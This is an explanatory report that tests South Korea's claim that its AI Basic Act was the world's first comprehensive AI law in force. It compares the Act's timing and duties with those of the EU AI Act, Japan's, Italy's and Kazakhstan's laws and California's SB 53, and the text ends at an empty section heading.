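# South Korea's claim that its AI Basic Act is the world's first comprehensive AI law in force

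## What did South Korea claim, and who said it?

South Korea's AI Basic Act, a national law on artificial intelligence, took effect on 22 January 2026. Its full title is the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, and the Ministry of Science and ICT administers it. News organisations in several countries reported that day that South Korea now had the world's first comprehensive AI law, and some attributed that description to the government. The European Union had adopted its own regulation, the EU AI Act, in 2024, with duties that start in stages. South Korea's claim to be first therefore depends on its exact wording, which varied between speakers.

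Legislators introduced an AI bill in July 2020, and more than four years of argument followed. The ruling and opposition parties eventually agreed to merge 19 separate bills into one, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024). The National Assembly's science committee approved the merged bill on 26 November 2024, the Legislation and Judiciary Committee approved it on 17 December, and the full Assembly passed it on 26 December. Asiae's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act* reports a vote of 260 to 1 with 3 abstentions. The vote came little more than three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law, at a time when the parties agreed on little else. The government officially published the law on 21 January 2025, and the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2025) lists it as Act No. 20676.

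Much of the Act is about promoting industry. It provides for a national AI plan every three years, a national committee under the president, an AI safety institute, and state support for research, training data, data centres, start-ups and skilled staff. A smaller group of articles places duties on companies. Article 31 requires them to be transparent with users, and Article 32 requires safety measures. Article 34 sets out the responsibilities of firms that work with high-impact AI, meaning AI in listed areas such as health care, hiring and lending that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. The cyber-risk analyst Seungmin Helen Lee reported in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026), written for the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, that lawmakers like to describe 80 to 90 per cent of the Act as promotional.

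### Four stages in the life of a law

Lawyers distinguish four things that news reports often confuse: enactment, entry into force, application and enforcement. Suppose a parliament votes in March for a law on electric scooters. The vote is the enactment, and it binds nobody yet. In June the law enters into force, which makes it legally valid, but its text may delay some duties. Application is when a particular duty takes effect. Rental firms might have to fit lights from June, while riders need helmets only from the following January. Enforcement is how police and inspectors secure compliance, through checks, orders and fines, and they may choose to give only warnings for the first year.

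If a neighbouring parliament passes its own scooter law in May, with every duty binding from July, newspapers there could call it both the second scooter law in the world and the first to apply in full.

Korean uses *sihaeng* for a law's taking effect and *jiphaeng* for its enforcement by the authorities, but English versions of Korean texts often translate *sihaeng* as "enforce". *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is headed "Enforced January 22, 2026" and "Enacted January 21, 2025". The "enacted" date is when the law was promulgated, almost four weeks after the Assembly's vote. A Korean report in English that the country is the first to "enforce" an AI law may therefore mean only that the law has taken effect, without implying any inspections or fines.

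### What officials said

The Ministry of Science and ICT initially described the Act as the second of its kind in the world, in a release of December 2024. A note below listed a United States executive order of October 2023 and the EU AI Act of June 2024 among the rules that leading countries had already prepared. Eleven months later, the ministry published a draft of the enforcement decree, the presidential decree that sets the thresholds and details the Act leaves open. The accompanying release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), does not claim that the Act is the first either.

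At the end of December 2025, Asiae's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly* reported a ministry announcement that the Assembly had amended the Act. The article's next sentence referred to the "world's first AI Basic Act taking effect" in January. It is unclear whether the ministry or the newspaper supplied the phrase "world's first".

On 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect, the government issued a statement in Korean. *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026), an English summary by the regulatory news service MLex, describes the Act as the "second AI framework law enacted globally after the EU AI Act". The news agency AFP also reported that the ministry had called the law the second of its kind to be enacted. The ministry's position on the order of enactment therefore seems unchanged since 2024.

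The attribution of "first" to the government comes from Reuters, whose Seoul reporter, Kyu-seok Shim, wrote on 22 January that the country had introduced "what it says is the world's first comprehensive set of laws regulating artificial intelligence". Shim quoted no official using those words. In the story, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, says instead that the law would give a "critical institutional foundation" to the country's ambitions in AI. *South Korea Enacts Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the Malaysian outlet Business Today, draws on the Reuters report and keeps the attribution, writing of "what it calls" the world's first such law.

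AFP quoted a narrower statement from President Lee Jae Myung: "The AI Basic Act comes into full effect today." The quote contains no comparison with other countries.

Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister in charge of AI policy, made the most direct official comment on being first when he briefed reporters in Seoul two days before the Act took effect. He played the point down but did not withdraw it, saying, "This is not about boasting that we are the first in the world" (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, Korea Herald). He added that the ministry was working "from the most basic level of global consensus".

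Jie also reported that officials did describe the Act's safety duties for frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at any given time, as a world-first legislative step. The Korean rules call such systems high-performance AI and define them by criteria that include the use of at least 10^26 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, in training. Jie contrasted this technical threshold with the European approach, which Jie said depends mainly on how a company uses AI. The officials' claim covered only these safety duties, so whether it is true does not depend on how one judges the Act as a whole.

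### First at what?

Yonhap, South Korea's main news agency, made the broadest claim. It reported on 22 January that the country had "formally" enacted a comprehensive law on the safe use of AI, becoming the first in the world to do so. Yonhap used "enacted" for the day the Act took effect, thirteen months after the Assembly's vote. Other outlets republished the story widely, without the attribution Reuters had included. It ran in Kyrgyzstan as Kabar's *S. Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law* (2026) and a day later in Laos as KPL's *Republic of Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law* (2026).

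Several Korean outlets wrote of enforcement or implementation instead, and acknowledged that Europe had legislated earlier. The technology news site Digital Today reported that South Korea would be the first country to enforce such a law because the European Union's similar act was "scheduled to take effect in 2027". FnNews' *World's First Implementation of AI Law* (2025), an editorial in the business daily Financial News, said in its opening sentence that South Korea was second to enact such a law but first to implement it. It attributed the difference to a European plan to postpone full application of the rules by 16 months. FnNews' *As the 'AI Basic Act' Becomes the First in the World* (2026), published four days before the Act took effect, described it as the first comprehensive AI law in "full operation" and warned the government against becoming so attached to the label that it ignored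 businesses' worries.

Kim Dong-young gave both rankings in *South Korea enforces world's first comprehensive AI law*, a report for the Korean news service AJP. Kim opened by describing the country as the first to enforce a comprehensive AI law, then wrote in the next paragraph that it was "the second jurisdiction after the European Union" to enact one.

AFP worded the claim more carefully, reporting that South Korea was the first country to have a wide-ranging AI law "take full effect", which allows for another law that had taken effect in part. Channels TV in Nigeria ran the story as *South Korean Law To Regulate AI Takes Effect* (2026), and LexisNexis has a fuller copy, *South Korean law to regulate AI takes effect*. AFP cited South Korean media for the claim that the law was the first comprehensive one to take effect, and the ministry for the claim that it was the second to be enacted.

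Another version of the claim counts only laws passed by individual countries, which excludes the European Union's. Seungmin Helen Lee (2025), in *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations*, wrote seven months before the Act took effect that South Korea had become "the first nation in the world" to pass a comprehensive legal framework for AI. Lee acknowledged in the next sentence that the European Union already had one. In July 2026 Lee made the distinction explicit, calling the Act the first "official national" framework of its kind, after the one the Union had passed for its member states.

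Another version of the claim is based mainly on the law's contents rather than its date. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, argued in a Korean-language edition of its analysis (ITIF, 2025) that South Korea was the first country to combine AI strategy, industrial promotion and regulation in one act. The foundation saw this as both a strength and a weakness, because badly drafted regulation could undermine the promotional parts. Ten days before the Act took effect, Jie (2026) similarly wrote in *Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI* that no other country had yet tried to put both the regulation and the promotion of AI into one law.

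### Second after the European Union

For most of 2025, South Korea's law had usually been described as the world's "second" of its kind. Asiae called it that when reporting on the Assembly's vote. In *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, the law professor Kyoungjin Choi called South Korea the second country, after the EU, to enact a comprehensive regulatory law on AI. American trade officials told exporters the same in the U.S. Commercial Service's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act* (2025).

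Some sources still ranked South Korea second after the events of January 2026. OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national policy database entry that an analyst updated in July, describes the country as the second to enact such legislation. Yet the entry names two predecessors, which would make South Korea third. They are the American executive order and the EU AI Act, the same two that the ministry had listed in December 2024. Also in July, the Korean business news site Edaily marked six months of the Act with a headline about the tasks that remained behind the title of "second in the world" (in Korean, *segye du beonjjae*).

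 The article is Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

Most of these rankings are based on enactment, so they are compatible with a claim that the Korean law was the first to take full effect. The exception is Choonsik Yoo (2026), *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, published by MLex on 21 January 2026. Its headline puts the EU first on implementation too, although the article describes South Korea as the second jurisdiction to "adopt" a comprehensive regime.

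European and Korean sources have also called the EU AI Act a world first. The European Parliament, as AFP noted, says that it adopted the "world's first rules on AI" in June 2024. *인공지능(AI) 시대의 새로운 국면, AI 규제와 기업 리스크 관리 전략* (2024), a guide for companies by Deloitte's Korean practice, called the act the world's first AI regulation law. In August 2026, Lee and Nam's ZDNet Korea article *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수* (2026) still called it the world's first AI law, while describing South Korea's as fully in effect.

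### Why being first mattered

The government's larger ambition was to put South Korea among the world's three leading countries in AI, alongside China and the United States, a group that Korean officials call the "AI G3". The idea is older than the Act. Lee traced a version of it to a 2019 national strategy, which aimed to make the country the third most digitally competitive by 2030. When the Assembly passed the Act, then science minister Yoo Sang-im called it a milestone towards the top three and expected it to reduce uncertainty for companies and encourage large investments. Bae, who succeeded Yoo, linked the enforcement decree to the same goal in November 2025 and the Act itself in January 2026. The goal also comes first in the National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), or Korea AI Action Plan, which is the government's programme for 2026 to 2028.

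Jie reported that policymakers believed an early start would let South Korea help shape international norms on AI ethics and safety while the United States remained deadlocked over legislation and the European Union was revising its rules. Kim Kyeong-man told reporters that the Act was a matter of "setting a benchmark to move forward globally", according to Digital Today. Officials also argued on domestic grounds that clear standards at the outset would spare companies later penalties or service interruptions. Lim Mun-yeong, the vice chairman of the presidential council on AI strategy, told the Korea Herald that the country could not "delay indefinitely" without harming its competitiveness.

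The push to be first drew criticism. A professor of international law in Seoul, speaking anonymously to Jie, called it "a policy race for headlines, not sustainable governance" and argued that international credibility requires coherence and inclusiveness as well as speed. Lim Jung-wook, co-head of the Startup Alliance, which represents young technology companies, told Reuters that founders felt "a bit of resentment" and wanted to know why South Korea had to go first when important details of the rules were still unsettled.

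## Was the EU AI Act already in force?

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, nearly eighteen months before South Korea's AI Basic Act did on 22 January 2026. If the EU regulation counts as the same kind of law, the Korean law was not the first comprehensive AI law in force. It has a better claim to being the first to apply in full, because most of the EU regulation's duties on companies had not yet begun when the Korean law took effect.

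### The timetable in Article 113

Article 113 of the EU AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, with three exceptions. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the original wording online in *Article 113*. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, the twentieth day after its publication on 12 July, but companies did not have to do anything differently that day. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which later amended the Act, confirms the date of entry into force.

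The first duties began on 2 February 2025, when Chapters I and II started to apply. Chapter II bans certain AI practices, including manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities in harmful ways. The AI literacy duty in Chapter I required providers (firms that put AI systems on the market) and deployers (organisations that use them) to make sure their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI.

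A larger group of chapters followed on 2 August 2025. They cover general-purpose AI models, governance, penalties and the bodies that certify high-risk systems, according to KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from a German occupational safety organisation. From that date, providers of general-purpose models had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most powerful models had further duties.

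Article 113 delayed one article of the penalties chapter, Article 101, which lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models. For a year, those providers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. The Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only on 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

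Under the original timetable, most of the remaining rules were to start on the general date of 2 August 2026. These included the requirements for high-risk AI in the areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and border control. The transparency rules in Article 50, which require that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot and that deepfakes be labelled, were to start on the same date. The rules for high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and toys, were to start a year later, on 2 August 2027.

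### One company on 22 January 2026

Suppose that on the day the Korean law took effect, a company was selling in Europe a chatbot built on a large language model it had released the previous October, a program that ranks job applicants, and an AI safety component for lifts. The EU AI Act already prohibited the company from selling a system that used any of the banned practices. It also required the company to take steps to ensure its staff's AI literacy, document its language model and publish a summary of the content used to train it. But the Act did not yet require the chatbot to tell users it was a machine, and the high-risk requirements did not yet apply to the hiring program or the lift component.

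Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act's duties for such models, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a reference website on the regulation. On 22 January 2026, those duties therefore covered only models less than six months old, including some of the best-known ones, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.

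The table below shows each main duty's status that day and its start date under the Act as amended in July 2026.

| EU duty | Start date as the law stood on 22 January 2026 | Position that day | Start date after the July 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | Binding; fines depended on national law | Unchanged; two new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025 | Binding; any penalty depended on national law | Unchanged, but the duty is weaker |
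| General-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | Binding; no Commission fines until 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Older general-purpose models | 2 August 2027 | Not begun | Unchanged |
| Transparency towards users | 2 August 2026 | Not begun | Unchanged, with extra time for some systems to mark content |
| High-risk AI in listed areas | 2 August 2026 | Not begun | 2 December 2027 |
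| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Not begun | 2 August 2028 |

### Who could have imposed a fine?

Of the duties that already applied in January 2026, only the bans and the literacy duty could have led to a penalty under the Act, and only national authorities could have imposed one. Article 99, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, provides for fines for banned practices but leaves each member state to set its own rules on penalties. Each state had until 2 August 2025 to set these rules and to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. The first checks AI systems already on sale and can fine their suppliers, and the second oversees the bodies that certify high-risk systems.

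Most states missed the deadline. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the national plans, found that the majority were behind schedule a week before it. Tristan Marcelin of the European Parliament's research service used a different measure in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), counting the states on the Commission's list of national contact points. Only eight of the 27 were listed in March 2026.

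The best estimate is that between six and nine states had named both kinds of authority by 22 January 2026. It is based on a country-by-country table from the Future of Life Institute, which shows that by 17 June nine states had named both, twelve had done part of the work and six had named none. Judging by the dates of their laws and decrees, six of the nine had acted by 22 January: Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy and Slovenia. The table gives no dates for the other three, Cyprus, Lithuania and Malta. The German cabinet adopted its draft law only on 10 February, and France still had only a legislative proposal in June.

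This count is slightly too strict as a test of which states could impose fines, because it leaves out states such as Spain that had named a market surveillance authority but no notifying authority, which plays no part in fining companies. It is also too generous, because a state could name its authorities before it had adopted any penalties.

The Commission's updated timeline dates the start of enforcement at national and EU level to 2 August 2026, including for the bans and the literacy duty. This is probably because Article 113 did not make the chapter on market surveillance apply early, and that chapter contains many of the powers that inspectors use. In January 2026, a handful of states therefore had at most a legal basis for fining a company over a banned practice, without the full powers needed to detect such practices.

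### Where the year 2027 came from

Digital Today said South Korea was first because the EU AI Act would take effect only in 2027. That is wrong for the Act as a whole, which had been in force since 2024. Two groups of duties already applied, and the general date of application was in 2026.

Before the amendment, however, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gave 2 August 2027 as the date for a "full roll-out". In June 2025, the European Parliament's research service likewise expected the regulation to take at least three years to come fully into effect (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025, *AI Act implementation timeline*). A reporter who shortened "fully into effect by 2027" to "into effect in 2027" would have produced the Korean explanation.

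Another possible origin is the Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone the high-risk rules. FnNews had cited a European delay of 16 months, which would move the rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. But the postponement was still a proposal when the Korean Act took effect, and it did not affect the duties that already applied.

European institutions have also used these terms loosely. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the amendment, says the high-risk provisions "were due to enter into force on 2 August 2026", but they had entered into force two years earlier and were due to apply from that date. The Commission's timeline also describes most of the rules as coming "into force" in August 2026. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), a law firm's article on the AI Basic Act, similarly confuses enactment with entry into force. It credits the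 European Union with enacting the first AI law in August 2024, the month that law entered into force.

### The best case for South Korea

A defender of the Korean claim can argue that the date of entry into force is a poor measure because it depends on how legislators draft a law. South Korea published its Act in January 2025, and nearly all of its provisions took effect together a year later. The European Union's regulation entered into force within three weeks of publication, but its duties applied only later. Both methods gave companies time to prepare, though only the European one led to an early entry into force. On this argument, the fair comparison is between the dates when the duties began to apply.

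On that comparison, South Korea was ahead in two important areas. Its transparency duties and its duties for high-impact AI both applied from 22 January 2026, at least six months before the corresponding European rules were due to apply. If the company in the example had also sold its products in South Korea, it would have had to tell users there about the AI in its chatbot, and its hiring program would probably have counted as high-impact AI.

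Some provisions of the Korean Act took effect later than the rest. Korean statutes set their start dates in addenda at the end, and the KLRI edition has one set for the original Act, one for an amendment of October 2025 and one for an amendment that the government promulgated on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect. *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Shin & Kim, describes the January amendment. Some of its provisions, such as the reorganisation of the national AI strategy committee, started on 22 January. Others needed detailed rules first and were due to start on 21 July 2026, including preference for AI products in public procurement, help with the cost of AI services for disadvantaged groups, and a licensing scheme for new AI research institutes.

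Digital medical devices may be another exception. CSET's translation shows that the Act includes them in its list of high-impact areas by referring to the Digital Medical Products Act, and the original addenda may give that reference a later start date. The effect would be small, because the reference is only part of one of eleven items, and the same item also covers ordinary medical devices. The provisions that took effect only in July also matter little, because they mainly concern state support and procurement and do not delay the Act's main duties on companies. It is therefore a slight exaggeration to say that the whole law took effect in January, but nearly all of it did.

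The EU AI Act's bans on certain practices had applied for almost a year when the Korean Act, which has no article on prohibited practices, took effect. The European duties for general-purpose models had also started earlier. The first binding duties in a comprehensive AI law were therefore European, so a supporter of the Korean claim has to argue that South Korea's was the first such law to apply in full. A law with fewer duties is also easier to bring fully into force.

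The timetable also contradicts Yoo's headline, which put the European Union first on full implementation too, because the Union had not fully implemented its own law.

### The postponement of 2026

The Commission proposed the amending package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, failed to agree on it in April 2026 but reached a deal in May, as the technology law society SCL reported in *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council approved the amendment on 29 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the high-risk rules for the listed areas would have started.

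The European Union said in the amendment's preamble that technical standards for high-risk systems were late, that national authorities had not been set up on time, and that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much. The amendment therefore postponed the rules for the listed areas by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

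The amendment also changed the AI literacy duty, which already applied. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. Two new bans started on 2 December 2026, one on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Providers whose systems were generating synthetic content before August had until the same day to add machine-readable marks to it.

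The Union did not postpone the other rules due to apply on the general date, 2 August 2026. The Article 50 transparency rules began to apply that day, apart from the extra time allowed for marking. The European Commission's AI Office also gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In that announcement, the Commission warned that effective enforcement would depend on member states properly designating and funding their authorities.

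South Korea would have been ahead even without the European postponement. Under the original timetable, the last European rules for high-risk products would have started in August 2027, more than 18 months after the Korean Act. South Korea's claim to have applied a nearly complete law before the European Union was therefore already sound in January 2026, whether or not the proposed postponement was adopted. The postponement has since lengthened the gap to more than 30 months. For high-risk AI in the listed areas, the closest European counterpart to South Korea's high-impact AI, the gap has grown from about six months to more than 22.

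High-risk systems already on the market when the European rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If full application means that no system has a transitional exemption, the European rules will not fully apply until after August 2028.

The EU AI Act still entered into force first, and its bans were the first to bind companies. The longer gap does not show that South Korea was better prepared, because both governments faced companies that wanted more time and rules that still lacked detail. The European Union responded by postponing the duties, while South Korea kept its start date and promised to hold back most investigations and fines for at least a year.

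## Had any other law come first?

Some versions of the claim are only that South Korea was the first country with a comprehensive AI law in force, which leaves out the European Union because it is not a country. But Kazakhstan's AI law took effect on 18 January 2026, four days before the Korean Act. It covers AI across sectors, places duties on companies and carries fines, so the Korean claim is true only if "comprehensive" is defined in a way that excludes the Kazakh law. Japan and Italy had national AI laws in force even earlier, though there are good reasons not to call either one comprehensive.

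| Law | In force | Covers AI across sectors | Binds companies | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI promotion law | 4 June 2025, with some chapters up to three months later | Yes | Barely: they must cooperate with government measures | None, though the government may name companies |
| Italy's Law 132/2025 | 10 October 2025 | Yes, with special rules for some sectors | Partly: it adds some duties to disclose AI use | Yes, including new criminal liability |
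| Kazakhstan's AI law | 18 January 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, fines of up to about $1,730 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,300), generally held back during the grace period |

### What "comprehensive" has to mean

Japan's parliament passed its AI law on 28 May 2025. According to Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, an official summary, the law took effect on 4 June. Two chapters were to follow within three months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*. The law created a strategy headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister, and requires a national AI plan.

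The Japanese law imposes few duties on companies. The official outline says they "shall cooperate" with government measures. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide for lawyers, says that the law has no penalties, but that under Article 16 the government can advise and publicly name companies that neglect their obligations. The government wanted Japan to be the most "AI-friendly" country in the world, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes the absence of strict rules as deliberate.

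If a comprehensive law is one that deals with AI as a whole, Japan's came more than seven months before South Korea's. Japan's law can be excluded only if a comprehensive law must also impose real duties on companies. The Korean Act meets that condition, but Mulrenan (2026), in *South Korea hopes to become AI leader*, counted only six articles out of 43 that impose obligations on businesses.

Italy's law does bind some businesses. The official text, Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), requires employers to tell workers about their use of AI in cases set out in an older employment decree. Lawyers, accountants and other professionals must tell their clients which AI systems they use. Sandonnini's *Entra in vigore la legge 132/2025* (2025) also reports new criminal and civil liability and protection against deepfakes. In *La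 nuova legge italiana sull'IA* (2025), the law firm Cleary Gottlieb called Italy the first EU member state with a comprehensive framework law on AI.

However, Article 3(5) of the Italian law rules out any new obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the EU AI Act. The Italian law uses the EU Act's definitions and names the agencies that will supervise the Act in Italy. Because it was designed to supplement the EU Act, it is reasonable not to count it as a comprehensive law. But the EU Act's bans also applied in Italy by October 2025, so a company there had more AI rules to follow than the Italian law alone contains.

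China's interim measures of 2023 are narrower in a different way, because they cover only generative AI. *AI Watch*, a guide to AI rules around the world by the law firm White & Case, describes them as the country's first specific administrative regulation on generative AI services. They bind companies, but they would not cover a program that ranks job applicants without generating content. Government agencies, not the legislature, issued them, which may explain why Mulrenan wrote in March 2026 that China had yet to enact laws directly targeting AI.

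### Kazakhstan's law, four days earlier

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed Kazakhstan's law on 17 November 2025. Article 31 of *On Artificial Intelligence* (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2025) brought the whole law into force sixty calendar days after its first official publication. EY (2025) told clients in December that the date would be 18 January 2026, and The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advances Human-Centered AI With New Law, Governance Program, and UNESCO Assessment* later confirmed it.

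The law applies to AI in every sector and sorts systems into minimal, medium and high risk. Owners and holders of AI systems must manage risks throughout a system's life, review those risks at least once a year, protect the system against failures and unauthorised access, and keep documentation in proportion to the system's possible effects. They must also tell users about synthetic content, such as deepfakes, and anyone who distributes such content must label it in both machine-readable and visible form.

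Article 17 prohibits seven kinds of AI system, including those that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities or detect their emotions without consent, while the Korean Act has no such list.

Suppose the company in the earlier example had also sold its chatbot, hiring program and lift component in Kazakhstan. From 18 January it would have had to tell users that AI was providing the chatbot service, and to manage the risks of all three products. It could not have added emotion detection to the hiring program without the applicants' consent. The corresponding Korean duties, for the products they cover, began the following Thursday.

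Kazakhstan also attached fines to the law from the start. They are in an amendment to the country's code of administrative offences, which EY described a month before the law took effect. The amendment penalises failing to inform users about synthetic content that may mislead them, and failing to manage the risks of a high-risk system when this leads to harm such as injury to health or discrimination. According to White & Case, a large company is fined about $865 for a first offence, and for a second within a year it is fined about $1,730 and the authorities can also suspend or prohibit the system.

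The best argument for the Korean claim is that Kazakhstan's law defines high risk by what would happen if a system broke down or stopped working, such as an emergency or serious damage to the economy. A hiring program that works without interruption but rejects qualified women would probably not be high-risk under that definition, so the second offence would not apply. South Korea's act lists hiring as an area of high-impact AI and gives companies specific duties to protect the people affected.

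Other articles of the Kazakh law partly fill this gap. Article 6 contains a general ban on discrimination by AI systems, and Article 16 entitles users to an explanation of results that affect their rights. A stronger safeguard, the right to have a person review a fully automated decision, comes from a separate Digital Code, which was not due to take effect until 11 July 2026.

Another fair objection is that Kazakhstan's law was unfinished in January. The prime minister approved a plan for the detailed rules only on 14 January, and the ministry did not adopt its criteria for which software counts as an AI system until 1 April. For ten weeks, a company with a borderline product had only the law's general definition to rely on. South Korea was further along. Andrew Eichen, a lawyer at the American firm ZwillGen, wrote in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the presidential decree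 and the ministry's guidelines went "a long way" towards explaining how the Act would work.

In *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*, the Kazakh lawyers Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026) point out that the law also fails to define developers, distributors or integrators. This makes it hard to say who is responsible when a local firm builds a product on a foreign supplier's model, such as OpenAI's. The Korean Act defines developers and businesses that use AI in their products, and requires large foreign firms to appoint a local representative.

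Khamidullina and Greshnikov also considered the Kazakh fines too small to matter to medium and large businesses. This is a poor reason to prefer the Korean law, because Lee made the same criticism of its maximum fine of 30 million won, writing that it would not be meaningful to most medium-sized and large companies. That maximum is about twelve times the highest Kazakh fine.

Kazakhstan had a comprehensive AI law in force four days before South Korea. Its law has the features that distinguish the Korean Act from Japan's, Italy's and China's laws: it covers AI across sectors, binds companies and does not depend on another government's regulation. The Korean Act is more detailed on AI that makes decisions about people, and its implementing rules were readier, but the ordinary meaning of "a comprehensive law in force" requires neither.

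### Safety duties for frontier AI

The officials' separate world-first claim covered only the Act's safety duties for frontier AI. Jie reported it as a first for any country. Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry.

These duties apply only to high-performance AI. The threshold of 10^26 operations is a total for all of training, although Lee describes it as a rate per second. A system must also meet all the further conditions in the enforcement decree, including that it uses the most advanced technology and that its risks could seriously and widely affect life, safety or basic rights.

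The EU AI Act already had duties of this kind. Article 51 covers general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the Union. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Korean figure, and the Commission can add models below that level. Under Article 55, providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, more than five months before the Korean ones.

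A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe but would fall below the Korean threshold. One trained with 2 × 10^26 would exceed both thresholds, but the Korean duties would apply only if it also met the other conditions. Jie contrasts the Korean approach with a European focus on particular uses of AI. This is fair for the European rules on high-risk systems, but it leaves out the rules for general-purpose models, which also use a computation threshold.

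California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) also predates the Korean act, by three weeks. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and uses the same figure of 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. Most of these duties concern disclosure, so a defender of the Korean claim could argue that SB 53 is not really a safety law, even though it penalises large developers that do not follow their own frameworks. That argument does not apply to Article 55, which directly requires companies to reduce risks.

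The Korean Assembly voted for its law before California adopted SB 53 in September 2025, but six months after the European Union adopted its own law. The officials' claim is therefore wrong on both enactment and application. Jie's version, "first country", is literally defensible because the European Union and California are not countries, but it is still misleading. As White & Case explains, most of the EU AI Act applies directly in every member state, so a French developer of a new frontier model already had binding safety duties in France.

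### Firsts that South Korea can defend

South Korea has a stronger case based on when the laws were passed. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, five months before Japan passed its law, nine months before Italy and eleven months before Kazakhstan. Lee called the Act the "first official national" comprehensive framework after the European Union's. That is correct against all three laws if it refers to the Assembly's vote, but wrong if it refers to the date the Act took effect.

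Whether South Korea was first in Asia also depends on whether one counts from enactment or entry into force. Mulrenan, writing for the International Bar Association, reported that in January 2026 South Korea had introduced "Asia's first comprehensive legal regime for AI". South Korea enacted its law before Kazakhstan and Japan enacted theirs, but the law in Kazakhstan, which is in Central Asia, was in force before South Korea's. So was Japan's, if a law that mainly promotes AI counts.

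The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation claims that South Korea was the first country to combine strategy, promotion and regulation in one law. The English edition of its analysis, *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, makes clear that this claim also refers to the Assembly's vote. The European Union's law is not a good counterexample because it is mainly regulation, and neither is Japan's, which combines strategy and promotion with almost no binding rules.

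Italy and Kazakhstan later enacted laws that combine the three to some degree. Italy's law provides for a national strategy that ministers must renew at least every two years, measures to support industry, and the disclosure duties for employers and professionals. Kazakhstan's makes the government responsible for choosing priority sectors, sets up a national platform that offers computing power to developers, and imposes duties and bans. Both have less on strategy or regulation than the Korean Act, but both took effect before it. South Korea was the first country to pass such a law, in December 2024, but by January 2026 it was no longer the only country that had one.

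## How much of the Korean law could be enforced?

The AI Basic Act placed three sets of duties on companies from 22 January 2026, but the government believed that only one of them, the duty to tell users about generative AI and label its output, covered any existing product. The ministry also said it would hold back nearly all investigations and fines for at least a year. Most companies could therefore have broken the law during 2026 with little risk of a penalty.

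### Who had to do what

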